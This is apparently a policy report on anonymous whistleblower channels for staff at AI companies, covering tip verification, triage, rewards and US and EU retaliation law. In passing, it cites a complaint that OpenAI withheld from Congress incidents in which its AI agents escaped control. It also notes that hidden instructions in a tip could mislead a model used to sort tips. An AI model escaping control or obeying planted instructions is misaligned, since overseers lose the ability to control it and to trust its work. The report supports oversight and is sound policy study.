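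Independent graders can assess only what companies publish. According to *Call on AI Companies*, the Future of Life Institute complained in its summer 2025 safety index that a neutral assessment was impossible because Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral had not published their policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) nonetheless gave xAI 75% for its "speak-up culture", based on two sentences in the company's safety framework. In these, xAI promises that employees can report breaches anonymously and without retaliation, and says they may warn government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". The paper itself calls these protections "fairly light on details". The score is fair for a written promise, but it is little evidence of whether xAI's staff feel able to speak up.

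### What staff think of the lines

There is little good evidence on how staff view their companies' internal reporting channels. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) interviewed current and former staff and reports that a large share did not know about their company's internal reporting system or did not understand it. It does not say how many people it interviewed or how it found them. One insider expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers would automatically learn who had taken the training on internal reporting, which would make even asking about the reporting line risky.

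AIWI is also running an anonymous survey that it developed with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. The survey covers awareness of reporting channels and barriers to speaking up, and is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI plans to publish a report on the findings. People who distrust their employer may be more likely to respond, so the results may overstate how common distrust is.

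AIWI has to confirm that the unnamed people who take its survey work at these companies, as a tip line would. It relies on how it recruits them, on trivia questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and on searches for contradictory answers. These checks are good enough for a survey, where a few impostors barely change the averages, but would be too weak for a tip line, where one impostor could prompt a regulator to investigate an innocent company. AIWI also advertises "no metadata collection" while explaining that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. The two statements may refer to different data, but an engineer worried about being identified would want to know what each one covers.

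*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers stay quiet about safety concerns in meetings for fear of damaging their reputation. These workers may still be willing to use an anonymous line, so the figure is evidence that such lines are needed rather than that workers distrust them. "AI workers" may include many people outside the leading companies.

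*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examined 30 whistleblowers in various industries and found that only 13% had reported anonymously. This low rate does not show that few people want anonymity, because researchers can study a whistleblower in detail only if they know enough about the person. Many of the whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would act on their report, and over time they tended to turn to more independent recipients outside the organisation.

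### California's hotline and the EU inbox

California's attorney general runs a whistleblower hotline for reports of lawbreaking, and SB 53 lets covered employees use it to report catastrophic dangers too. The attorney general passes each report to the appropriate authority. State law requires officials to keep the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential during the initial review, but sets no such rule for later stages. It also does not require them to tell the caller what happened to the report. Beginning in 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the reports from AI staff. The state's Office of Emergency Services separately takes reports of critical safety incidents from AI companies and the public.

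The European Union has the most suitable official channel so far. In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, opened an online inbox for whistleblowers called the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It is open to people with a professional connection to those providers, or to providers of other AI systems that the office supervises. They can write anonymously in any EU language, attach documents, and return to the inbox to follow the report's progress and answer questions. eucrim lists employees, contractors, shareholders and board members among those who may use it.

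The tool accepts reports about prohibited practices, transparency, high-risk systems and general-purpose models, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. A member of the public complaining has to use a separate form and give a name and contact details, as the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* explains. The Commission does not say how it stops an outsider from using the anonymous form. If it cannot tell insiders from outsiders, its staff have to judge each report by its contents.

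The AI Office can do more with a good report than most other recipients can. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and, since August 2026, fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Judging by their web addresses, the AI Office's tool and OpenAI's line both run on Integrity Line, a commercial hotline product. Each client should have its own inbox, so OpenAI shouldn't be able to see reports to the AI Office. But staff at many companies may come to depend on the security of one supplier.

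### The SEC, Congress and inspectors general

AI staff in the US have no federal channel specifically for reporting AI dangers. The SEC takes tips about breaches of securities law, such as lying to investors about a model's safety tests. Its procedure for anonymous tips does more to separate names from tips than any other official route. A tipster who wants to stay anonymous and still qualify for an award has to use a lawyer. The lawyer checks the client's identity, keeps the signed form and submits the tip without the name. SEC staff send any questions to the lawyer and don't learn the client's name until they are ready to pay an award.

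However, the lawyer knows both the name and the tip, so the arrangement is not double-blind. The lawyer confirms the client's identity but not their employer, because outsiders can also win awards.

An award is 10% to 30% of what the government collects when penalties exceed $1 million. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* credits the programme with more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) reports that enforcement has since slowed and awards have shrunk, though regulators still prioritise conduct involving AI.

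AI staff can write to a member of Congress or a committee. Congress has no standard procedure for these reports, so each office decides how to check the writer's job, protect their name and reply. A member can then press the company in public. After the 2024 dispute over OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements, Senator Grassley asked the company for records of every employee's request to disclose information to federal authorities, and for the number of SEC investigations it had faced. Unlike a committee's subpoena, such a letter does not compel an answer. Koch, Turner and Scorah cite a complaint that OpenAI was "refusing to tell" members of Congress about other incidents in which its agents had escaped control.

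An inspector general can help only with matters that concern the inspector's own agency. An engineer on a Pentagon contract would go to the Pentagon's inspector general, whose hotline accepts anonymous complaints. Investigators cannot easily question someone who leaves no contact details, so an anonymous complaint has to contain enough evidence to start an inquiry by itself.

### The White House accord

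In September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". According to Koch, Turner and Scorah, one of its four commitments is to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

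These reported terms give staff no way to report concerns. An auditor may interview employees, but the terms don't let employees approach an auditor uninvited or promise them anonymity. The risk is real, since OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, its contact for an outside evaluator, two days after the company signed. The standards due in January could still add a staff channel. This would be useful because an auditor with access to the company's records could check a tip without asking the company, which would reveal that somebody had spoken.

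### Advice from outside

AIWI helps insiders decide what to do, but it does not investigate companies. Its Contact Hub connects them with specialised nonprofits and lawyers who work for free, and AIWI also offers grants towards legal defence. Staff can reach AIWI through encrypted email, the messaging app Signal or a form on Tor.

AIWI also runs Third Opinion, the service that lets insiders ask independent experts about a problem in general terms. Questions go through a secure platform, and the insider helps choose the experts. Their advice could stop a mistaken report before it harms anyone. Because the experts see only what the insider can safely describe, they can judge whether a problem sounds serious but can't confirm that it exists.

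AIWI recommends talking to an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern, even inside the company, which is good advice for anyone who has time.

### The channels against the double-blind design

The table compares these channels with the parts of a double-blind line. "None described" means that the operator has not published any method.

| Channel | Proof that an unnamed sender is an insider | Can the reader be kept from the name? | Anonymous replies | Holds a tip for a match | Who assesses the tip |
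|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Integrity Line | None described | Yes | Yes | No | Compliance, with subject experts |
| Anthropic's scaling-policy line | None described | Yes | Yes | No | Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Minimum under SB 53 | Not required | Yes | Monthly updates | No | The company |
| California's hotline | None described | Only if the caller withholds it | Not required | No | The attorney general or another agency |
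| EU AI Office's tool | None described | Yes | Yes | No | The AI Office |
| SEC, through a lawyer | Lawyer checks identity, not employment | Yes, until an award | Through the lawyer | No | SEC staff |
| Congress | Depends on the office | Depends on the office | Depends on the office | No | Congressional staff |
| Pentagon inspector general | None described | Only if the caller withholds it | Difficult | No | The inspector general's investigators |
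| AIWI's Third Opinion | None described | Yes | Yes | No | Independent experts |
| Psst | Lawyers can check | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lawyers |

No channel yet lets recipients verify that an anonymous sender works at the company while a third party holds the sender's name. Existing channels also don't make it impossible for their own staff to open unmatched tips. Psst's lawyers promise to wait for a match, but they could break that promise.

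The EU AI Office would need to add the least to run a verified anonymous tip line, because it can already question an anonymous insider and demand the company's documents. A tipster can already attach a zero-knowledge proof of employment to a report, but the office has no duty to check the proof or give it any weight.

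## Sorting true tips from false ones

Proof of employment would help the AI Office, or any other office that receives tips, decide which to read first. Suppose an office receives 1,000 tips about AI companies in a year. Insiders send 100, of which 40% are true, and outsiders send the other 900, of which 2% are true. The office has 58 true tips, or 5.8% of the total, and does not know which ones they are.

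The office then introduces a check that 90% of insiders pass. So do 1% of outsiders, perhaps because they stole a password.

| | From insiders | From outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips received | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| True tips received | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| Tips that pass the check | 90 | 9 | 99 |
| True tips that pass | 36 | 0.2 | About 36 |

About 37% of the tips that pass the check are true. If each tip takes a day to investigate, the office finds a true one about every three days with the check, compared with every 17 days without it.

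However, about 22 of the 58 true tips fail the check. Four of these come from insiders who could not prove their employment, such as contractors without a company email address, and the other 18 or so come from outsiders. Harry Markopolos, an analyst at a rival investment firm, would have failed too. He correctly warned the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for years that Bernard Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme.

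The office should therefore read the tips that pass the check first, but keep those that fail. If its staff had time for only 200 tips and picked them at random, they would find about 12 true ones. If they read the 99 verified tips first and then 101 of the others, they would find about 39. They could do better by skimming the unverified tips for claims that anyone can test, such as a prompt that makes a public chatbot misbehave.

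These results depend heavily on the invented rates. If only 15% of insiders' tips were true, 14% of the tips that passed the check would be true. If instead 10% of outsiders passed the check, the share would be 21%.

### What hotline records suggest

Company hotlines provide the best figures on how often staff reports turn out to be true. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX, which also runs Anthropic's reporting site, reports the median rate across organisations. By this measure, investigators found 50% of named reports and 34% of anonymous ones to be at least partly correct. Anonymous reports made up 55% of the total at the median organisation, compared with 56% in Safecall's benchmark (2026).

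People tend to give their names when reporting things that are easy to confirm, so the gap between named and anonymous reports does not show that anonymous people lie more. Only 7% of reports about an imminent threat and 8% of those about data privacy were anonymous, and investigators confirmed 83% and 74% of all reports on these subjects. For discrimination, 40% of reports were anonymous, and investigators confirmed only 32% of all reports. Investigators also find it harder to question someone they cannot call. At the median organisation, only 31% of anonymous reporters returned to the system after filing.

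NAVEX leaves out reports that contained too little information to judge. If those reports are more often anonymous, the real gap is wider. A bigger problem is that the organisation receiving the complaint usually decides whether it was correct. For example, organisations confirmed only 16% of retaliation reports, which they have an interest in rejecting.

The 40% rate for AI insiders is therefore plausible but may be too high, because many hotline reports concern matters such as rude colleagues, which are easier to judge than whether a model is dangerous.

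A company that receives many reports is not necessarily in trouble. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies and found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. In an earlier version, which Stubben and Welch summarised in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), companies that used their reporting systems more by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much companies differ, had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

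Stubben and Welch think reports help managers fix problems before anyone sues. Another possible explanation is that well-run companies both encourage reports and get sued less. Companies that used their reporting systems more were also older and more profitable. In a smaller sample of large companies, those with weak governance used the systems less.

The research gives another reason to keep outsiders' tips. According to NAVEX's *The value of whistleblowing and hotline reporting*, companies with more second-hand reports from outsiders had fewer and smaller government fines in later years. The researchers did not find the same pattern for first-hand reports. This is also only a correlation, but a supplier or an employee's spouse may well hear about a problem that nobody inside is willing to report.

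### Following one tip through the office

Suppose a verified engineer writes that a company's new model gives useful help with making a pathogen, and that a manager removed this result from the safety report. The release is three weeks away.

At intake, the first reader looks for a deadline, a threat to life and any sign of classified material. They store details that could identify the engineer in a separate file that few colleagues can open. They also separate what the engineer saw from what the engineer heard or inferred. For example, the engineer may have seen the test result but only heard from a colleague that the manager removed it.

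The office should ask follow-up questions that many insiders could answer but an impostor could not, such as which team runs the biology tests. Asking what the manager said to the engineer in private would be much riskier, because the answer could identify the engineer. The office can also ask what a document is called and who keeps it, but should never ask the engineer to fetch it, because that could add an entry to the access log. Since most anonymous reporters never return, the first form should include the most important questions.

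Even one good question can help a lot. Suppose 80% of people with true tips answer it correctly, compared with 20% of people with false ones. Of 100 verified tips, 37 are true and 63 are false, so about 30 true tips and 13 false ones come with a correct answer. A correct answer therefore raises the chance that the tip is true from 37% to about 70%. A second question adds less if someone could learn both answers from the same office gossip.

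**Corroboration.** The office now looks for evidence that does not depend on the engineer. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, list four kinds of information that could show whether a company follows its own safety rules. In this case the office could use all four:

- The organisation chart shows who could change the safety report.
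- Earlier drafts show whether the result was ever in it, and when it disappeared.
- Interviews with staff may explain why.
- Records from the testing system show whether the model gave the answers at all.

An office with legal powers should request all dangerous-capability tests since January, so that the company can't tell which one the office is investigating. It should order the company to preserve its records at the same time. Interviewers should ask perhaps 20 people the same broad questions, including some people who could not know the answer. If two of them repeat a rumour they heard at the same lunch, the office should count their accounts as one piece of evidence.

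Technical experts then judge how serious the result is. They need to know how much the model adds to what a web search would provide, and whether the version due for release still gives the answers. If possible, they should repeat the test themselves, because the engineer may have described the result accurately without knowing that another team had since fixed the problem.

Few offices can act on every kind of tip. This office might send the SEC evidence that a company lied to investors, and send California's attorney general evidence that it breached SB 53. Each new recipient could expose the engineer, so the office should ask for the engineer's consent before referring a tip and pass on only the general version where that is enough.

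**Feedback.** The EU's Whistleblower Directive normally requires authorities to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. For the median organisation in NAVEX's data, the typical case took 28 days to close in 2025, up from 21 the year before. Both timetables are too slow for this engineer, so the office should handle tips about upcoming releases separately. Because the tipster might be acting on the company's behalf, the office can confirm that it has read the tip but should mention its plans only once the company knows about them.

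### Experts and secure rooms

The Madoff case shows why an office needs specialists. Markopolos had explained in detail why Madoff's returns were impossible, and the SEC's inspector general later criticised the inexperience of the staff who had investigated Madoff.

Homewood and colleagues considered several kinds of reviewer for AI companies, including large accounting firms, which know how to audit, and specialist evaluators such as METR, which know how to test models. For the most thorough reviews, they suggest combining a large accounting firm with experts in the relevant field. A tip office would need a similar mix, with an experienced interviewer, a lawyer, someone who tests models, and outside specialists such as biologists.

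Many of the best-qualified experts have worked for the companies they would judge, own shares in them or hope to work there. The office should ask about these ties before showing an expert a tip. An expert from the same small field may also recognise the engineer's writing, so the office should give experts a rewritten version of the tip.

The office would also need strong security. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest logging every file a reviewer reads, limiting each reviewer to the files they need, and keeping the most sensitive documents in a guarded room where reviewers check devices in and out. The pathogen test needs an isolated computer, because the model's answers could help someone cause harm. LawAI wrote in 2025 that such an office would fit most naturally in whichever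 agency collected reports from leading AI developers, which at the time was the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. A small nonprofit would struggle to provide this security and should probably forward the most dangerous material to officials unopened.

Sorting tips takes staff. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Critics have complained that only 30 to 50 employees sift them, which would mean 540 to 900 tips per person each year.

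### A fair hearing for the company

The manager may have removed the result because the test was faulty. The company should have a chance to say so before anyone fines or publicly accuses it. But it can't respond properly to a vague allegation, and a detailed one may identify the engineer.

The office should treat the tip as a lead and build the case from other evidence. It can then show the company the test records and drafts it obtained from the company, and keep the tip secret. If the case depends on the engineer's word alone, the office should ask whether they are willing to testify. If they refuse, it should not penalise the company. Similarly, in American criminal cases, *Roviaro v. United States* (1957) usually lets the government keep an informer's name secret, but not if the defendant needs it for a fair defence.

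Regulators already have procedures for hearing the accused company's side. Before recommending charges, SEC staff usually send the company a Wells notice, which describes the likely charges and invites a written reply. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission must share its preliminary findings with a provider of general-purpose models and hear the provider's response before imposing a fine. The Whistleblower Directive also protects the identity of accused people during an investigation, which matters because they may have done nothing wrong.

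The office should secure the records before contacting the company, which could otherwise delete evidence or start looking for the source. With a release three weeks away, the office might then give the company a few days to reply. A nonprofit can't demand records, but it can ask for comment before publishing, as newspapers do.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

An office also needs people to send it tips. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker studied what motivates whistleblowers. They drew the 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each case, they spent 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews and news reports to fill in 58 data fields.

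At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have moral motives, at least 33% had a grudge and 27% had a financial motive. Some had more than one motive. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43% to 57%. The lower figure in each range counts unclear cases as "no" and the higher counts them as "yes". Four people received death threats.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample includes only people whose tips succeeded, and that it favours famous cases. The sample therefore can't show what causes people to report or what makes a tip succeed. Colleagues who stayed silent may have had equally strong morals. To learn what leads people to report, a researcher would have to compare those who reported with those who stayed silent, or compare similar workplaces with and without an anonymous line. Beri and Baker did collect some information about silent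 colleagues, but considered it too sparse and imprecise to publish.

### Paying for tips

Beri and Baker want AI whistleblowers to receive a share of any penalty, as SEC tipsters do. They suggest paying more than the SEC's 10% to 30% unless the penalties are large enough. They argue that AI staff who report wrongdoing may give up very lucrative careers in a small industry where everyone knows each other. They also cite a review of experiments which found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing.

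Lawsuits over fraud against the US government also provide good evidence. The False Claims Act lets private individuals bring these suits and keep part of what the government recovers. When court rulings raised the likely rewards, people filed more lawsuits. The government joined a larger share of them, and a larger share settled, so the extra cases were not mostly worthless.

Rewards might also attract false tips. Beri and Baker reply that the concern should be how often false tips succeed. If they often led to fines, companies would have less reason to obey the law, since they might be fined anyway. This is true, but even a false tip that fails uses up investigators' time. Rewards could also weaken people's moral motives, though Beri and Baker say experiments on this have had conflicting results. A tipster who expects a share of the penalty may also wait for the wrongdoing to grow. To discourage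 this, the SEC pays less to people who unreasonably delay reporting, and it reduced eight awards for such delays in fiscal 2025. A tipster who leaves a report in an escrow for a year might also receive a smaller award.

A more basic objection for AI is that a reward set as a share of the penalty requires a penalty, so an engineer who warns of a legal but dangerous release would get nothing. Penalties under SB 53 are also small compared with AI salaries. If California paid 30% of the maximum penalty for one violation, a tipster would receive $300,000. Daniel Kokotajlo risked equity worth about $2 million when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

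SEC awards are also unpredictable. The agency awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in fiscal 2025, then denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. But by the end of that fiscal year, it had made 65 awards worth more than $158 million (Smoak, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, 2026). Future awards may be harder to win because they depend on successful enforcement, and SEC enforcement actions fell to 348 in fiscal 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026).

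An AI office could instead cover legal costs and lost pay for anyone whose warning about a serious danger proves well founded, even if the company broke no law. This would help whistleblowers who would get nothing from a share of penalties, and it would give people little reason to invent a tip.

#### Paying someone without a name

When an anonymous tipster reports to the SEC through a lawyer, the agency does not learn the tipster's name until it is ready to pay an award. A tipster who goes only to a nonprofit cannot collect an award, because the SEC rejects claims from people who did not give it the information themselves. If the penalties are large enough for an award, the SEC posts a notice online, and the lawyer has 90 days to file a claim. The SEC then checks that the client is eligible; its own employees, for example, are not. It publishes its decision with the names removed and pays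 the award from a fund financed with penalties.

An AI office could avoid learning the whistleblower's name by letting a lawyer confirm that the client is eligible, receive the money and pass it on. The lawyer could prove that the client sent the tip by producing the tip's receipt code. The lawyer, the bank and probably the tax authorities would still know who received the money, and the office would have to trust the lawyer's word about eligibility. This seems reasonable for small awards, but the public would probably expect the office to know whom it was paying if the award were several million dollars.

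### Malicious, mistaken and AI-written tips

Ten of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had a grudge, and their tips still succeeded. An angry employee may still have noticed a real problem, which may even be why they are angry. The office should judge a tip by its evidence rather than the tipster's motive, although a known grudge is a good reason to look for independent confirmation.

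Lying to a federal agency is a crime in the United States, and the EU directive requires penalties for knowingly false reports. These laws do little to deter someone the authorities cannot identify, so an anonymous line has to deter false tips by making them unlikely to succeed. This is another reason never to penalise a company based on a tip alone.

Honest mistakes are probably more common than lies. In the example, 54 of the 90 insiders who pass the check are wrong, and most of them may have misread a test or missed a later fix. Punishing such mistakes would deter people with true tips. The office should explain the error to the insider if it can without revealing company secrets, because the insider may otherwise conclude that the office ignored the warning and go to a journalist.

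A few people can also overwhelm an office with tips. According to the SEC, two people sent about 12,000 of its 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, and the same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. One-time tags show when several tips come from the same person, so the staff of an anonymous line could use them to group tips by sender and read a few from each.

Language models now let anyone write thousands of plausible tips. Suppose they raise the number of outsiders' tips in the example from 900 to 9,000 without adding any true ones. Only 0.6% of all tips would then be true. With the same check, the office would have 180 verified tips, and 20% of them would be true. That share is lower than in the original example, but the office can still read all 180.

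The office should not reject a tip because it reads as if a chatbot wrote it, since a careful insider may have used a model to disguise their writing style. Forged evidence is a more serious problem. A model can produce a convincing test report, so a document's appearance proves little. The office can ask for details, such as when the test ran and how many questions it used, and compare them with the company's own records. For an email, it can check the mail server's signature.

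If the office uses a model to sort tips, hidden instructions in a tip could mislead the model. The model should only suggest the order in which to read tips, and a person should at least skim every verified one, which at 180 a year is less than one per working day.

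## Legal protection against retaliation

An employer may work out which engineer sent a tip and fire them, however carefully the office handles it. The engineer may then have a retaliation claim, but winning usually requires proving that the employer knew or suspected who had reported, and a good anonymous tip line is meant to keep the employer from learning or guessing this.

### How a retaliation claim works

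A worker in the United States generally has to prove four things:

1. They made a report that the law protects, given its subject and its recipient.
2. The employer knew about the report or suspected it.
3. The employer punished them, for example by firing or demoting them.
4. The report helped to cause the punishment.

The employer can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the report.

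The outcome of a retaliation case can depend on who has to prove what, as Wallen Lawson's case against the paint maker PPG shows. Lawson told the company's anonymous ethics hotline that his supervisor wanted staff to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour, so that the shop would have to discount it and PPG would not have to buy it back. He also told the supervisor that he would not take part. PPG later fired him and blamed his poor sales. A federal trial court ruled against Lawson because he had not shown that this explanation was a pretext. In 2022 California's Supreme Court held that this was the wrong test. Under state law, Lawson only had to show that his report was a contributing factor in his firing. PPG then had to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired him anyway.

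Suppose a report contributed to an engineer's dismissal, but the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have fired them anyway for missing deadlines. The engineer would lose if they had to prove that the report made the difference. Under California's test, however, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. That standard requires the company to show that this is highly probable, and 60% is not enough.

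Federal law uses the same test for people who report shareholder fraud at public companies. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that these workers do not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. The test still has limits, and in 2025 an appeals court ordered a new trial in the same case because the judge had told the jury that a report counted if it merely "tended to affect" the employer's decision.

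### When the employer says it did not know

A company cannot have fired someone because of a report it did not know about. Lawson had confronted his supervisor in person, but if he had used only the hotline, PPG could have argued that the supervisor did not know who had complained.

Timing can suggest that the employer knew, but courts treat it cautiously. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the Supreme Court held that a gap of 20 months suggested no causal link. It also held that an employer that learns of a complaint may go ahead with a plan it was already considering.

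The company's own search for the source may supply better evidence. If a security team compared the tip with the Slack archive and narrowed the source to three people, its records would show whom it suspected and when. The executive who signed the dismissal might not have known about any of this. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a case about hostility to a military reservist, the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor causes an unbiased manager to fire someone. The same reasoning could apply if a security team recommended firing the engineer on a pretext. But the engineer would normally see the team's records only after starting a case, and the company may be able to withhold some of them if its lawyers ran the search.

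#### Sealed proof of having reported

An anonymous tipster may also struggle to prove that they reported anything. A tip line could solve this with a sealed statement that the tipster opens only if the company punishes them:

1. The engineer writes a statement with their name and a copy of the tip, and adds a long random number.
2. Software on the engineer's device turns all of this into a hash, which the engineer sends with the tip.
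3. The line signs the hash and the date, and returns them as a receipt.
4. The engineer leaves the statement, the random number and the receipt with a lawyer.
5. If the company fires the engineer, the lawyer can give all three to a court, which recalculates the hash and checks the line's signature.

The hash reveals nothing until then. Without the random number, anyone who had the tip could try every name in the staff directory until the hash matched. The date stops someone from inventing a report after losing their job.

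No tip line for AI staff appears to give anonymous tipsters a way to prove later that they wrote the tip. An anonymous tip to the SEC comes closest in the United States, because the tipster's lawyer keeps a signed form. The code names and receipts that drop boxes issue are weaker evidence, since they show only that someone has the code, not who wrote the tip. In Europe, the Whistleblower Directive lets each country decide whether to issue official certificates confirming that a person qualifies for protection. It also protects people who report anonymously and are later identified.

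Sealed proof would establish that the engineer reported, but not that the company knew. An engineer who fears dismissal can have a lawyer tell the company who sent the tip, so that if it fires them soon afterwards, it can't claim it didn't know. But the engineer then gives up anonymity for a legal claim that may take years, which isn't worthwhile unless the company already suspects them.

#### Suspicion and mistaken identity

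A company may also punish someone who did not send the tip. In the earlier example, the company narrowed 4,000 staff to three suspects, only one of whom had sent it.

California's Section 1102.5 deals well with retaliation against employees wrongly suspected of whistleblowing. An employer may not retaliate because it "believes that the employee disclosed or may disclose information", so an employee who disclosed nothing can sue. The section also protects relatives of a suspected whistleblower who work for the same employer. SB 53 has no similar wording for either group.

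Federal courts have been fairly sympathetic to workers punished on suspicion of protected activity. In *Reich v. Hoy Shoe* (1994), an appeals court held that an employer may not fire a worker on suspicion of having complained to safety inspectors. In *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), a police officer was demoted from detective after colleagues saw him with a candidate's yard sign, which he was collecting for his bedridden mother. The Supreme Court let him sue even though he had not engaged in the political activity he was suspected of. That ruling rests on the First Amendment, which binds governments but not private AI companies.

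The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would forbid retaliation "because of any lawful act done by the covered individual". A company could argue that this doesn't protect an employee it wrongly suspected of whistleblowing, because that employee had done no such act. Congress could fix this by copying California's wording, which covers retaliation based on what the employer believes.

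On a tip line that uses one-time tags, innocent suspects can clear themselves by proving cryptographically that their own tag differs from the tag on the tip, but these proofs can expose the whistleblower. In the earlier example with three people, the tip carried the tag 18. If persons 1 and 3 proved that their tags were 3 and 16, everyone would know that person 2 had sent the tip. An employer could ask all its staff for such proof and treat a refusal as a confession, so the law should forbid employers from asking.

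### Four laws compared

The table compares the two California laws, the EU directive and the federal bill.

| Law | Who is covered | What the worker must show about the cause | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees who manage the risk of serious AI safety incidents | The report was a contributing factor | Court orders against retaliation, and legal fees |
| Section 1102.5 | Employees generally | The report was a contributing factor | Lost pay and other damages, legal fees, and a penalty of up to $10,000 |
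| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants, shareholders and others | Nothing beyond the report and the harm that followed | Full compensation and interim relief, under national rules |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill | Current and former employees and independent contractors | The report was a contributing factor | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages |

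Under all three American texts, the employer then has to meet the clear-and-convincing standard. The federal bill takes its burdens of proof from 49 U.S.C. 42121(b), a law that protects aviation workers, and does not itself contain the phrase "contributing factor".

The directive requires less proof from the worker. Once the worker shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had justified reasons. The worker does not have to prove that the employer knew about the report, although an employer that can show it did not know should be able to defeat the presumption. Sealed proof of a report is therefore more valuable in Europe than in the United States, because the report is one of the two things the worker must prove. The presumption does not help a worker who is wrongly suspected of reporting,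 because that worker has no report to prove.

SB 53 covers the fewest people. The vetoed SB 1047 would also have covered corporate officers and any contractors or unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Under SB 53, an engineer who trains models and happens to see a colleague's alarming test result is probably not a covered employee. That engineer has to rely on Section 1102.5, which requires a suspected breach of law.

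10 U.S.C. 4701 separately protects engineers on Pentagon contracts. They can complain to the department's inspector general and, if the department has given them no remedy after 210 days, go to federal court. The contributing-factor test also applies to these cases. No agreement or condition of employment can waive the rights in the statute, but a case may still have to go to arbitration. In *Robertson v. Intratek Computer* (2020), an appeals court held that the same wording in a related statute did not prevent arbitration.

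#### Arbitration

Many American employers require staff to settle disputes before a private arbitrator. These hearings are usually held in private and without a jury, so the public may never learn what the worker reported. California passed a law against requiring such agreements as a condition of employment, but in 2023 a federal appeals court held that federal arbitration law overrode it. An engineer who sues under Section 1102.5 may therefore have to go to arbitration instead of court.

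The federal bill would override these agreements for the claims it creates. An engineer could go to the Labor Department and then to a jury, whatever their contract required.

#### The route through the Labor Department

The bill would send a retaliation claim through these stages:

1. The engineer files a complaint with the Secretary of Labor.
2. The department investigates. If it finds reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated, the aviation procedure requires it to order the company to take the worker back, and an appeal does not suspend that order.
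3. If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the engineer did not cause the delay in bad faith, the engineer can sue in a federal district court.

The bill gives workers up to six years to sue, but they must first file a complaint, and the aviation procedure allows only 90 days for that. Unless Congress clarifies this, an engineer who relies on the six-year limit and waits a year may be too late to file the complaint.

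In recent years the department's investigators have upheld only a few percent of whistleblower complaints outright, although many more ended in settlements. For many engineers, the main value of filing a complaint would be the right to go to court after six months.

### A $300,000 salary and $2 million in shares

Suppose a company fires an engineer who earns $300,000 a year. The engineer finds a job with the same salary after six months, but loses $2 million in unvested shares that they would have earned in equal parts over the next four years. The table leaves out interest, legal costs, changes in the share price and any shares from the new employer.

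| Calculation | Salary | Shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the engineer lost | $150,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,150,000 |
| Double back pay, counting salary only | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Double back pay, including shares due in those six months | $300,000 | $500,000 | $800,000 |
| Double back pay, including all the shares | $300,000 | $4,000,000 | $4,300,000 |

The bill does not say whether shares count as back pay. If the court counts only salary, doubling it covers about 14% of the loss. The court could cover the shares through compensatory damages or "any other appropriate remedy", which the bill also provides for, but the engineer could not rely on this when deciding whether to report.

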